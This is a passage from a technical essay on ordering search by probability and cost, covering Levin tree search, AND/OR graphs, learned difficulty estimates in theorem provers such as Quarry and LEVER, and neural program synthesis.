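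For a tree of alternatives with known probabilities, Geiger and Barnett's method finds the best order in time proportional to at most the square of the number of nodes. Finding the best order becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT, when a step can require several earlier steps that other branches share. It is also NP-hard for graphs that mix alternatives with sets of goals that the program must solve together, even if every individual attempt is certain to succeed. For some restricted classes, Greiner and Orponen's *Probably Approximately Optimal Derivation Strategies* gives an efficient algorithm that learns a nearly optimal strategy from examples.

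### When the costs are unknown

A search program can seldom predict how long an attempt will take. Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, avoids the need for such predictions by giving each candidate a share of the time in proportion to its probability. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the search in phases. In phase i, the search runs every candidate program for up to 2^i × P steps, where P is the candidate's prior probability. If none succeeds, the limit doubles in the next phase.

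A candidate that needs t steps finishes in the first phase where 2^i is at least t/P, so candidates with a high P/t finish early. This is the same ratio as before, but the search doesn't require knowing t. Because the probabilities add up to at most one, a phase takes at most 2^i steps. The last phase has a limit below 2t/P, and the earlier phases together take less time than this, so the whole search takes less than 4t/P. (Solomonoff gives 2t/P, which fits the case where the last limit is exactly t/P.) The search will therefore find a program that has a prior probability of one in a thousand and takes 5 seconds to run within 20,000 seconds.

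Solomonoff also states that this search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method if the probabilities contain everything known about the problem and the only way to learn a candidate's running time is to run it. If the program may revise the probabilities as it goes, the limit is four times as long. He warns that this does not solve artificial intelligence, because someone still has to get the relevant knowledge into the probabilities.

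### Levin tree search

A learned policy supplies such probabilities for a search tree. The probability π(n) of a partial solution n is the product of the policy's probabilities for the steps that lead to it. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) shows that a search that always extends the most probable partial solution may never find a solution, even when one exists. In the paper's example, the policy gives each of two branches probability 1/2. The left branch is an endless chain with one possible step at each point, so every state on it keeps probability 1/2. The right branch splits in two at every level, so its states soon fall to 1/4 or less, and the search never gets to them.

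Their remedy, Levin tree search, also counts depth. It always extends the partial solution with the lowest value of

(depth + 1) / π(n)

and it finds a solution n* after at most (depth of n* + 1) / π(n*) expansions. The proof is short. Let c be the score of the solution. Every state the search has extended scores at most c, so a path that ends at state n contains at most c × π(n) states. The probabilities of the separate path ends add up to at most one, so all the paths together contain at most c states.

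For example, if the policy gives probability 0.9 to every correct step of a 20-step solution, the bound is 21 / 0.9^20, or about 173 expansions. If it gives only 0.1 to two of the steps, the bound rises to about 14,000, still far below the million leaves of a binary tree of that depth. The program doesn't need a success estimate for this. A policy alone doesn't identify dead ends, but the score gets worse with every step the search takes into one, so the search eventually tries another branch.

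The bound is useless if the policy gives a necessary step a probability near zero. Orseau and colleagues suggest mixing the policy with a uniform one, which gives every step the same probability. They tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, using a policy that solved about 65% of the levels without search. The search solved all of them in 6.6 million expansions, but two levels accounted for about 3.9 million of these. Mixing in 1% of the uniform policy cut the total to 5.0 million. LAMA, a general-purpose planner with hand-designed heuristics, needed 3.2 million.

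Levin tree search is also a poor choice when there are many solutions but each is improbable. If half the states at depth d are solutions and the policy gives every step equal probability, the search expands at least 2^d states before reaching a solution. Sampling steps from the policy down to depth d finds one half the time.

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts*, applied Levin tree search to small language models, using the probability a model gives to its own next step as the policy. They compared it with a depth-first search that, on two of the three kinds of task, also asked the model whether each step was valid. Levin tree search did at least as well in every setting. With Llama 3.1 8B, it solved 70.4% of a set of logic problems, compared with 49.0% for depth-first search, and the two tied at 47% on sorting short lists. Depth-first search also commits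 to one branch early, so these results don't show that the model's judgements were worthless. Both searches stopped at the first finished answer, right or wrong, and the bound covers only how soon that happens.

### Adding an estimate of the distance left

Levin tree search makes nearly full use of the policy. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, prove that for any policy and any search method, there are trees on which the method needs almost as many expansions as the bound allows. To do better, a program needs some other information, and they add a learned estimate h of how many steps remain. If g is the number of states on the path so far, the more aggressive version of their method, PHS*, scores a state by

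(g + h) / π(n)^(1 + h/g)

The numerator is the predicted length of the whole solution. The denominator is the solution's predicted probability, assuming the remaining steps are about as probable as those so far. Suppose one path has 4 states, probability 0.4 and an estimated 12 steps to go, and another has 8 states, probability 0.2 and an estimated 4 steps to go. Both algorithms try the path with the lower score first. Levin tree search scores the paths 10 and 40, so it picks the first, while PHS* scores them 625 and 134 and picks the second.

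The heuristic improves the bound if it penalises the rest of the explored tree more than the path to the solution, and worsens it if it penalises the path more. Orseau and Lelis trained each method from scratch on three puzzles and tested it on 1,000 problems of each puzzle. The table gives the number solved, with the average number of expansions per solved problem in brackets.

| Method | Guided by | Sokoban | The Witness | 5 × 5 sliding tiles |
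|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search | Policy | 1,000 (2,640) | 1,000 (520) | 9 (39,006) |
| Weighted A* | Distance | 1,000 (3,729) | 999 (18,345) | 1,000 (1,990) |
| PHS* | Both | 1,000 (1,522) | 1,000 (782) | 1,000 (2,867) |

The policy guided search better than distance did in The Witness, a path-drawing puzzle, but much worse in sliding tiles. PHS* did best only in Sokoban, but it was never far behind, which matters for a program that has to work in domains nobody has tuned it for.

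Levin tree search multiplies the policy's probabilities all the way from the root, so a few low-probability steps early on make everything after them look improbable. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) in effect starts a new search at every state and divides the effort among these searches according to a weight for each state. With an uninformative policy, finding a 40-step solution in a binary tree takes on the order of a trillion expansions. If the weights single out the state halfway along the solution, each half takes on the order of a million expansions, divided by the share of effort it receives.

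*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights from a learned estimate of the remaining distance, which worked well in most of its tests. Training was less stable in games with deadlocks, such as CraftWorld, where making the wrong item can use up materials the player needs. In CraftWorld, the trained method averaged 2,515 expansions per problem with these weights, and 1,348 when the weights also reflected how the states cluster together. Like the distance-fitting heuristics described earlier, the distance model learned only from solved paths, so it may overrate dead ends.

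### What a failed attempt changes

The ratio rule treats the branches as independent, but a failure in one is often evidence about the others. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analyse a simple case. There is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. Someone opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing.

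| Drawers found empty | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the object is in the desk at all, but more likely that it is in the next drawer. The chances of all the remaining places rise by the same factor, so the order of search doesn't change. The changing odds matter only for deciding when to give up.

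The order does change if a solver can miss a solution that is there, as solvers often do. Suppose exactly one of two branches contains a solution, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and an attempt on the right branch succeeds half the time. The first attempt should go to A, because it has a 30% chance of success there and only 20% in B. If it fails, the probability that the solution is in A drops to 43%, so B should come next. A program that kept its original estimates would go on trying A. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (1969) covers this case when the searcher may also give up. If the reward is the same wherever the object is found, the best strategy at each step is either to search a place with the highest current ratio of detection probability to cost, or to stop.

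A failure can also make related branches less likely to succeed. Suppose ten branches of a proof search all use the same unproved lemma, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each branch works with probability 0.3, and if it is false, none does. An eleventh branch avoids the lemma and works with probability 0.1. If every branch takes the same amount of computation, the program should start with one of the ten, since each has a 15% chance. After one failure, the other nine each have a 12% chance. After two, the remaining eight each have just under 10%, so the program should try the eleventh branch next. A program that treated the ten as independent would try all of them before the eleventh.

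Finding one drawer empty makes the next drawer more likely to hold the object, but when a branch fails, the next branch that uses the same lemma becomes less likely to succeed. A score that depends only on the state can't reflect either change. Monte Carlo tree search partly corrects for this by averaging each result into the estimates for the states above it, but its basic form doesn't update the estimates for related states it hasn't tried. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff passes on a similar idea for Levin's search, which is to give less time to a program that has printed nothing for a long while and more to one that has already printed most of the required output correctly.

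Two branches with the same estimated chance of success can still need to be searched differently. Suppose each has a 50% chance of success on the next attempt. In the first, attempts are independent, so ten attempts almost always include a success. In the second, an unknown fact determines whether all attempts succeed or all fail, so after one failure there is no reason to try again.

### Opening a branch for what it reveals

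Some steps are worth taking even though they can't solve anything themselves. Suppose exactly one of two branches contains a solution, with even odds, and each takes 100 steps to search. Starting with either branch takes 150 steps on average. If a one-step test can identify the right branch, the total falls to 101. But the test can't produce a solution, so ranking by either probability or the ratio rule puts it last.

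The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this idea precise around 1990. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision that follows it, minus the loss from the delay it causes. So a computation that can't change the decision wastes time, however accurate its result.

Information also matters when some solutions are better than others. The economist Martin Weitzman gives the example of two research projects. Alpha costs 15, takes a year and yields 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years and yields 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest, alpha alone is worth about 55.5 and omega alone about 19.7. Yet the best plan is to start with omega and turn to alpha if omega fails. This plan is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha, because having alpha as a fallback makes omega's low average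 matter less.

Weitzman's rule assigns each project a reservation price, the reward already in hand at which the project is only just worth trying. The researcher tries projects in descending order of price and stops when the best reward so far exceeds every remaining price. Here the prices are about 56 for alpha and 58 for omega. If every success brings the same reward R and there is no interest, the price is R − c/p, so ranking by price is the same as ranking by p/c.

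A single number per option can allow for some of the value of information, but only if opening one option reveals nothing about the others. Othar Hansson and Andrew Mayer removed that restriction in heuristic search in the late 1980s. They treated a heuristic score as evidence about the outcome and combined the scores of many states by the rules of probability, so that a new score could change the estimates for other states. This takes more computation than looking up one score per state, but a program needs something like it to calculate the value of a test. For example, the one-step test above saves 49 steps on average if both branches are still unsearched. If the program has already searched one of them and found nothing, the test only adds a step.

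## When one step leaves several subproblems

In the examples so far, the branches were alternatives, and one success was enough to end the search. But many steps leave several subproblems, and the program must solve all of them. A proof by induction needs a base case and an inductive step, and code that calls two unwritten functions needs both of them. The search has to compare whole sets of subproblems, and it isn't obvious how to combine the success estimates for the subproblems in a set into one estimate for the set.

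### AND/OR graphs

An AND/OR graph represents both kinds of choice. An OR node is a goal, and solving any one of its children solves it. An AND node is a decomposition of a goal into subgoals, and solving it requires solving every child. A complete solution includes one decomposition for each of its goals and all the subgoals of that decomposition, so it is a subgraph rather than a single path.

*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple model that splitting a goal can greatly reduce the work of search. If a prover has b options at each step and a proof takes L steps, blind search takes about b^L attempts. With three options and 12 steps, that is 531,441. If a decomposition leaves four independent subgoals of three steps each, the total falls to 4 × 3³, or 108. An uneven split, into one subgoal of nine steps and three of one step, still takes 19,692 attempts,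 nearly all of them on the longest subgoal.

### Product, minimum and sum

If subgoals succeed or fail independently, the chance of solving all of them is the product of their separate chances. The prover HyperTree Proof Search combines its estimates this way.

Another rule estimates the chance of solving every subgoal as the chance of solving the hardest one. This is an upper bound, because solving them all includes solving the hardest. It is exact when one hidden factor determines every outcome, for instance when a solver can solve every goal up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

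A third rule estimates the total number of attempts a decomposition will need. If each attempt at a subgoal succeeds with probability p, and the program can keep making independent attempts, it needs 1/p attempts on average. The rule adds up these averages over all the subgoals.

Suppose one decomposition leaves ten subgoals with a 0.9 chance each, and another leaves two with a 0.6 chance each:

| Rule | Ten subgoals at 0.9 | Two subgoals at 0.6 | Better choice |
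|---|---|---|---|
| Product of chances | 0.35 | 0.36 | Two, barely |
| Minimum chance | 0.9 | 0.6 | Ten |
| Sum of expected attempts | 11.1 | 3.3 | Two, easily |

All three rules use the same success estimates, so better estimates wouldn't remove the disagreement. The right rule depends on whether the program can retry and whether the subgoals tend to fail together. If the estimates recorded only whether a solution exists, each would be 0 or 1, and the product and the minimum would always agree.

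The sum rule can work without learned estimates. Proof-number search, which Victor Allis devised for solving games, counts every open subproblem as 1. It adds these counts at AND nodes and takes the lowest total at OR nodes, which gives the smallest number of open subproblems that, if solved, could complete the solution. Learned estimates can replace the 1s. Adding them lets some errors cancel, but taking the lowest total favours the option the model has underestimated most.

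### Which required subproblem to try first

When a program must solve every subgoal, it can abandon a decomposition as soon as one fails, so it should order the subgoals to find any failure with as little work as possible. Suppose subgoal A has a 0.9 chance of success and takes 1 unit of work to attempt, while B has a 0.3 chance and takes 5 units. Starting with A takes 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 units on average, while starting with B takes 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.3, so the program should start with B, the harder subgoal.

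In general, starting with A costs c_A + p_A × c_B, and the same comparison as for alternatives puts A first exactly when

(1 − p_A) / c_A > (1 − p_B) / c_B

This is the probability-over-cost rule with the chance of failure in place of the chance of success. The ratios are 0.1 for A and 0.14 for B. If B cost 10, its ratio would drop to 0.07, so the program should start with A. *Optimal Depth-First Strategies for And-Or Trees* (Greiner, Hayward and Molloy, 2002) gives the rule for any number of independent tests.

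They also study trees that mix AND and OR nodes, using the example of a baby who likes food that is sweet, or that contains milk together with fruit or cereal. The probabilities are 0.3 for sweet, 0.8 for milk, 0.2 for fruit and 0.7 for cereal, and each test takes one unit of effort. The obvious method works from the bottom up. It puts the lowest group of tests in the best order, treats the group as a single test with its own probability and average effort, and repeats this one level higher. In this example, it tests for sweetness, then milk, cereal and fruit, stops as soon as the answer is known, and uses 2.428 tests on average.

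A slightly better plan tests for cereal first. If the food contains cereal, it tests next for milk and then, if necessary, for sweetness. If the food doesn't, the order is sweetness, fruit and milk, so the plan tests for sweetness before it has settled whether the food contains fruit or cereal. This plan takes 2.392 tests on average.

The saving is tiny here but can be huge in larger trees. Greiner and colleagues prove that the bottom-up method is optimal for trees with one or two levels of AND and OR nodes. For deeper trees, they prove that finishing each subproblem before leaving it can take, for example, n^0.99 times as much work as the best plan, where n is the number of tests. Finding the best plan is NP-hard when the same test appears in several places or when outcomes are correlated.

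### When subproblems depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities can give absurd answers when the subproblems are related. In the discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of dialogues between AI safety researchers, a commenter called Vaniver pointed out that half of all numbers are even and half are odd, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that a number is both. Nate Soares had already used even and odd numbers to warn against describing a solution by a list of properties without checking that they are compatible. He suggested producing a concrete example that has all of them.

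Rohin Shah replied that the same method can also give an answer that is too low. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4. Multiplying these gives 12.5% for both, but the true figure is 25%, because every number divisible by 4 is even. He saw no reason to expect the errors to be mostly too high or mostly too low, since one property can make another more likely or less likely.

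Shah's point seems right for a single estimate, but a search compares many candidates, and he agreed that repeating the estimate over all of them would produce systematic errors. A program that gives each number a 25% chance of being both even and odd, and treats the numbers as independent, will calculate a 99.7% chance of finding one among 20. Ranking decompositions by the product of their subgoals' chances has a similar problem, because it favours decompositions whose subgoals conflict in ways the product doesn't account for.

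Suppose a step in proof search leaves two goals, to show that n is even and to show that n is odd, with n not yet chosen. A prover can easily prove either goal alone by picking a suitable n, so a success estimate near 1 is correct for each goal, but no n satisfies both. The prover has to choose n before it splits the goal, or score the two goals together.

Subgoals can also be logically separate but likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a solver can't handle the topic of a theorem at all, and otherwise it independently solves each of ten subgoals with probability 0.947. Each subgoal then has a 0.9 chance overall. The chance of solving all ten is 0.95 × 0.947^10, or about 0.55, which is well above the product of the individual chances (0.35) and well below their minimum (0.9).

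A model could read a whole decomposition and predict whether the solver will finish all of it, which would remove the need to choose a rule. The training label would be whether the solver finished every subgoal. This keeps a single success estimate, but the model has to learn how subgoals interact, and each label takes more work to produce because the solver must attempt subgoals until one fails or all are solved.

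### Lemmas that serve several goals

The work needed for one subproblem can also depend on how the others are solved, because a program needs to prove a lemma only once to use it in several places. Suppose a theorem needs goals A and B. Each has a direct proof that takes 5 units of work, and each also follows immediately from the same lemma, which takes 6 units to prove. A program that minimizes the work for each goal separately would choose the two direct proofs, for a total of 10 units. Proving the lemma once and using it for both goals takes only 6.

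When no subgoal is shared, the program can find the solution that takes the least work in one pass from the bottom of the graph, adding the work for each subgoal at AND nodes and taking the smallest amount at OR nodes. When subgoals are shared, the best choice for one goal depends on the choices for others. If each of many goals follows from any one of several lemmas, the program has to find the collection of lemmas that covers every goal and takes the least work to prove. This is a version of the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

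Sartaj Sahni proved in 1974 that finding the minimum-weight solution of an AND/OR graph is NP-hard. *Revisiting the Complexity of And/Or Graph Solution* (2012) shows that the problem stays NP-hard even if every edge has weight 1 and no goal has more than two alternatives. So knowing exactly how much weight each subproblem's solution has on its own isn't enough to make the choice easy.

### Quarry and the hardest lemma

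Zhang and colleagues built Quarry, a system that chooses between decompositions by comparing the difficulty of their hardest subgoals. It proves theorems about programs, using Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. For short proofs it relies on CoqHammer, an existing tool that translates a goal into simpler logic, sends it to automatic provers and turns any proof they find into one that Rocq can check. CoqHammer is good at combining known facts but weak at induction and long arguments.

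Quarry first gives the hammer 30 seconds on a goal. If that fails, it goes through three stages.

1. It asks a language model for eight decompositions. Each consists of some lemmas and a script that proves the goal from them. Rocq checks the script while taking the lemmas for granted, and Quarry discards any decomposition that fails this check or merely restates the goal.
2. A learned model scores the difficulty of every lemma. The score of a decomposition is that of its hardest lemma.
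3. Quarry picks the decomposition with the lowest score and applies the same procedure to each of its lemmas, down to a depth of five.

Quarry tries only the top-ranked decomposition for each goal. If one lemma in it fails, Quarry gives up on the goal, even if the second-ranked decomposition would have worked. A ranking error is therefore more serious than in best-first search, which can go back and try another.

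The difficulty model has to be quick because running the hammer on every lemma of every decomposition could use up the whole time limit. It multiplies each of 28 features by a learned weight and adds the results. Nine features, such as length and the number of quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), come from the text of the lemma. The other 19 describe the goal after Rocq moves its assumptions into a separate list. They include the length of the remaining goal, the number of assumptions and the number of terms that refer to maps or sets.

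To train the model, Zhang and colleagues ran Quarry on 200 goals from projects that didn't appear in the tests. For these runs, it tried every decomposition instead of stopping at the first success. Training then used pairs in which one decomposition had succeeded and another for the same goal had failed. If s⁺ is the score of the hardest lemma in the successful one and s⁻ that of the hardest lemma in the failure, the penalty for a pair is

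max(0, μ − (s⁻ − s⁺))²

The penalty is zero once the failure scores at least a margin μ above the success. Another term keeps the weights small. The output is a ranking, not a probability. It reflects what Quarry could solve within its budget, not whether the lemmas are true. Longer goals and longer lists of assumptions generally raise the score.

One of the test theorems says that removing a certain kind of vertex from a graph leaves the maximum degree unchanged. The degree of a vertex is its number of neighbours. The human proof has more than 25 steps. CoqHammer couldn't prove the theorem alone, and all eight complete proofs that Zhang and colleagues sampled from GPT-5.2 failed Rocq's check. Quarry chose a decomposition into four lemmas with difficulty scores of 0.12, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.51, and its overall score was the highest of these. It rejected another decomposition that scored 0.89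 and included a lemma that needed a complicated induction. Three of the four chosen lemmas needed further splitting, and the final proof tree had 12 nodes.

The main tests used GPT-5.2 with ten minutes per theorem. CoqGym100 contains 100 theorems from a variety of projects, Wigderson100 contains 100 from a project on graph algorithms, and TransBench58 contains 58 problems translated from work on verifying programs in the language Rust. Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of them, against 48%, 39% and 3% for PALM, the strongest of the other systems. Zhang and colleagues also changed or removed parts of Quarry, with these results in percentages of theorems proved:

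| Version | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | TransBench58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Quarry | 55 | 52 | 16 |
| No ranking | 51 | 49 | 12 |
| Text features only | 49 | 51 | 9 |
| Features of the processed goal only | 54 | 50 | 14 |
| Sum of difficulties instead of maximum | 53 | 51 | 14 |
| Mean difficulty instead of maximum | 50 | 49 | 10 |
| No hammer | 41 | 23 | 9 |

Ranking added 4, 3 and 4 percentage points on the three benchmarks, or nine theorems out of 258 in total, whereas removing the hammer lost 47. The main results come from single runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran Quarry three times with a cheaper language model, the standard deviation was as high as 1.5 points, so a gain of three or four points on any one benchmark could be partly luck, although the gain appears on all three.

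Most of the benefit of generating several decompositions seems to come from Rocq's check. With only one decomposition per goal, Quarry proved 38, 35 and 4 theorems. With eight and no ranking, it proved 51, 49 and 7, probably because at least one of the eight was more likely to pass the check. Ranking the eight raised these figures to 55, 52 and 9.

A poor difficulty estimate can be worse than none. Ranking with text features alone did worse than no ranking on two of the three benchmarks. A short lemma can still be hard because of the definitions it uses. Even the full set of features doesn't cover what those definitions contain, so the estimate can miss difficulty there. The difficulty model learns its weights, but people who knew Rocq and program verification chose its features, so it still contains domain knowledge.

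The comparison between rules only weakly supports the maximum, which beat the sum by four theorems in total and the mean by 11. Zhang and colleagues' training procedure also uses the maximum, which may have given it an advantage. The proofs Quarry found were small. CoqHammer proved 41 of the 116 theorems without decomposition, and the other 75 proofs contained 200 lemmas, an average of fewer than three each. All the rules agree when there is one lemma, and they will often agree when there are two or three.

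Quarry attempts lemmas in the order the language model listed them and doesn't use its difficulty scores to choose which to try first. Starting with a lemma that is likely to fail quickly would save time on bad decompositions, but to apply the ordering rule properly, Quarry would need to estimate how likely each lemma is to fail and how long the attempt would take.

### LEVER and the cost of finishing a proof

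LEVER adds up costs instead. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, describe it as a search for proofs in Lean, another proof assistant, and it works on one AND/OR graph for the whole theorem. The value V of a node is the lowest cost of solving it:

V(decomposition) = the sum of V over its subgoals

V(goal) = the lowest value of cost(d) + V(d) over its decompositions d

Here cost(d) is the cost of producing decomposition d. A solved goal has zero remaining cost, and a false goal has infinite cost. When LEVER is minimising spending, it counts only expected future spending, not money already spent.

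A language model produces the decompositions, and asking it again may produce a better one. LEVER therefore gives every goal the further option of starting afresh, with an estimate of the effort required. It follows the options with the lowest estimates down from the theorem, works on the goals where starting afresh is expected to take the least effort, and passes the new estimates back up. To avoid reacting to small errors, it replaces an existing decomposition only if a new one is expected to need less effort by a set factor, which is 1.85 when the objective is to minimize computation.

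A language model sets the first price by placing the goal in one of seven price ranges, from under $0.016 to over $0.512. Its prompt includes 40 earlier goals with their actual costs. On goals held back for testing, it chose the right range 34% of the time and came within one range 75% of the time. Its prices were too low by a factor of about 1.5 on average. These calls account for only 0.89% of LEVER's total spending.

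LEVER then corrects the price as results come in. If V₀ is the first estimate and v₁ to v_k are the costs of the k decompositions found so far, the new estimate is

exp[(n × log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log v_k) / (n + k)]

The constant n sets how many real results the first estimate counts as. If n is 1, a goal with a first estimate of $0.10 and one decomposition that costs $0.40 gets a new estimate of $0.20. A failed attempt has no final cost to include, so LEVER multiplies the estimate by about 1.85. Unlike a score that depends only on the state, this estimate changes when attempts fail.

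Jain and colleagues give one example in which the estimates changed the search. LEVER priced a problem from the 1972 Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, at $0.72. The first decomposition left three subgoals with a total price of $1.54. This was more than 1.85 times the price of the original problem, so LEVER requested a new decomposition without attempting any of the subgoals. The second left two subgoals with a total price of $0.91, and LEVER proved both. The whole run cost $1.75. Since nobody finished the first decomposition, the example doesn't show whether rejecting it saved money.

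The main test compared LEVER with NearAI's agent on 80 Putnam problems, with a budget of $3 per problem. NearAI's agent works on the entire proof in a single long conversation. Both systems used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. LEVER solved 96.3% of the problems, and NearAI's agent solved 80.0%. Counting each unsolved problem as $3, the average cost was $0.95 for LEVER and $1.44 for NearAI's agent.

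These costs assume that both systems got the same discount for input the provider had recently processed. At the prices the provider actually charged, LEVER's lead was smaller. It solved 96.3% to the other system's 86.3%, at an average cost of $0.90 compared with $1.07.

The estimates probably explain only a small part of this lead. Jain and colleagues attribute the savings to shorter conversations. NearAI's agent rereads its whole history at every turn and took in 42.0 million tokens per problem, while LEVER handled each subgoal in its own conversation and took in 17.9 million. Jain and colleagues also say that rejections based on predicted cost are rare and that asking for a new decomposition doesn't always save money. LEVER also starts with an informal plan of the proof, which NearAI's agent doesn't have.

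The language model tended to split even simple problems, so LEVER also used the estimates to require a direct proof of any goal with a low enough estimated difficulty. This may have saved more work than the rejections did, but Jain and colleagues don't report a run without the estimates, so the effect of the estimates is unknown.

LEVER can also search for proofs with other qualities, such as low "impurity". Jain and colleagues measured impurity by counting how often a proof cites library theorems from outside the subject of the theorem being proved. They first estimated the impurity of every open goal as zero, since a proof may cite no such theorems. This optimistic estimate made any fresh start look better than a decomposition with known impurities, so LEVER kept starting again and the graphs grew huge.

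A* can safely use an estimate of zero when the graph is fixed and finite, because it eventually replaces those estimates with actual values. But a language model can always supply another decomposition, so LEVER never ran out of options with an estimate of zero. Jain and colleagues fixed the problem by giving every open goal an impurity of 4, the 25th percentile among goals from their calibration problems.

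With that change and a price of $0.10 on each impure citation, LEVER reduced impurity by 42% on 20 problems, compared with the proofs from NearAI's agent. Asking the agent to rewrite its finished proofs reduced impurity by 33% and cost about 50% more. As in proof-number search, every open goal starts with the same value, so the constant 4 does not help predict which goals are likely to be impure. LEVER compares decompositions by the number of goals they leave open and the impurities it finds while proving those goals.

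## Evidence from program synthesis

Program synthesis means searching for a program that meets a specification, often a few pairs of inputs and outputs. A computer can check a finished program by running it and comparing its outputs with the specification. Training data is also plentiful, because running a random program creates a new problem with a known answer. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups tried learned estimates under these favourable conditions.

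### Judging code before it can run

Nye, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Representing Partial Programs with Blended Abstract Semantics*, give the small example of finding a formula that turns 3 into 7 and 5 into 11, using x, the numbers 1 to 4, addition and multiplication. One answer is (2 * x) + 1. A search that fills one hole at a time will pass through partial formulas such as x + HOLE, which has no value until the hole is filled. Reasoning can still rule out some partial formulas. For example, HOLE * 2 is always even, and 7 and 11 are odd.

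Complete drafts can be misleading too. The formula (2 * x) * 1 gives 6 and 10, so it fails both tests, although changing one symbol would fix it. The formula 3 + 4 passes the first test, but both of its numbers would have to change. A search that scored drafts by the number of tests passed would rank the worse draft higher.

### Running the finished pieces

*Write, Execute, Assess* (Ellis, Nye and colleagues, 2019) avoided holes by building programs from the inside out. Its search keeps a collection of finished fragments, and each step adds a fragment or combines existing ones. An interpreter runs every fragment after each step, so the neural networks work from results instead of code. In one domain, where the target is a picture, a program to draw a wrench might add a circle, add a rectangle, and subtract the rectangle from the circle to make the jaw.

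The value function estimates the chance that a rollout of the policy will meet the specification. Ellis and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate random programs. They then ran it on problems and trained the value function to predict which rollouts would succeed.

They combined the two with sequential Monte Carlo, which works as follows:

1. Start with K empty programs, called particles.
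2. Extend each particle with a step drawn from the policy, and run the result.
3. Weight each particle by its estimated chance of success.
4. Draw K particles at random from this population, in proportion to their weights. The same particle can come up more than once.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the programs end. If time remains, start again with twice as many particles.

If four particles have estimates of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the best one leaves 2.4 copies on average and the worst two leave 0.4 each. A single run can permanently lose a good branch, as beam search can, but because the draws are random, a later, larger run may keep it.

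The picture language offers about 1.3 million possible next lines at each step. Ellis and colleagues trained on scenes with up to 13 shapes and tested on flat scenes with up to 30 and solid ones with up to 20. They counted a program as successful if its picture overlapped the target by at least 90%. The longest successful programs had 29 lines for flat scenes and 21 for solid ones, compared with 19 and 11 for the best versions with a component missing. The value function also improved beam search, so its benefit did not depend on sequential Monte Carlo.

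On 87 text-editing problems, the full system solved the most and used about a tenth as many expansions as earlier methods. Its training programs averaged about eight steps and never exceeded 30, yet it regularly found programs of 40 steps or more. This is good evidence that a system trained on small problems can solve larger ones, at least when the larger ones use the same building blocks.

The value function's task would make sense in any domain, but the interpreter has to be designed for a particular one. For text editing, Ellis and colleagues had to change the language so that unfinished programs produced meaningful output. For example, they split the function that cuts out part of a string into two, one for each end of the cut. Their interpreter also kept track of the text produced so far and the places where the next cut could fall.

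### Learning what a hole might do

Nye and colleagues tried to train neural networks to do what Ellis and colleagues had built by hand. In their system, each built-in function has a small neural network that takes vectors representing the arguments and returns a vector representing the result. Each hole also gets a vector, computed from the variables available at that point. Code without holes runs normally. For (2 * x) + HOLE with x = 3, the system computes 2 * x, converts the result, 6, into a vector, and feeds that vector and the hole's vector into the neural network for addition. The value function then compares the resulting vector with the desired output.

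Nye and colleagues describe the value as the probability that some completion works. However, they trained the value function on the policy's rollouts, so it learned to predict whether the policy would succeed, as in the earlier system.

One test domain was building towers from blocks. Suppose a draft says to build a column one block high and move right by HOLE, four times, but the target has columns two blocks high. No number in place of HOLE can produce the target. Programmers can write rules that detect such cases, for instance by tracking the minimum height at each position. This technique, abstract interpretation, never rejects a draft that could work, but it accepts many that can't. Compared with the hand-written rules, the learned value function kept about as many of the drafts that led to a solution and rejected more of the others. With the value function added, the policy also solved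 more problems for the same number of drafts examined.

Text editing allowed a direct comparison between the learned approximation and the hand-built interpreter. The learned system used the original language and beat the other purely learned methods, but it solved fewer problems than the system with the hand-built interpreter, so learning had replaced only part of the domain knowledge.

### Predicting the best program in a branch

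In some tasks it is easy to find a program that fits the examples but hard to find the one the user wants. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, writes text-editing programs from examples, and up to 10^20 programs in its language may fit one to three examples. To turn "Yann LeCunn" into "Y LeCunn", a program could take the first letter of the first word or the fourth letter from the end of that word. Given "Yoshua Bengio", the first program returns "Y Bengio" and the second returns "s Bengio".

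In *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018), Vijayakumar, Batra and colleagues predicted the score of the best fitting program in each branch, since predicting only whether one exists would be of little use. The score comes from a ranking function that favours programs likely to work on new inputs. *MaxCode* (2026) applies a similar idea to making code faster, with a language model that predicts the best reward reachable from each version of a program.

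Vijayakumar and colleagues used the predictions in a form of branch and bound. The search starts with the branch that has the highest predicted score, and explores the next branch only if its predicted score is higher than the actual score of the program already found. Standard branch and bound never discards the best solution, because it uses a guaranteed upper limit on each branch's score. This version can discard the best solution if the predicted score for its branch is too low.

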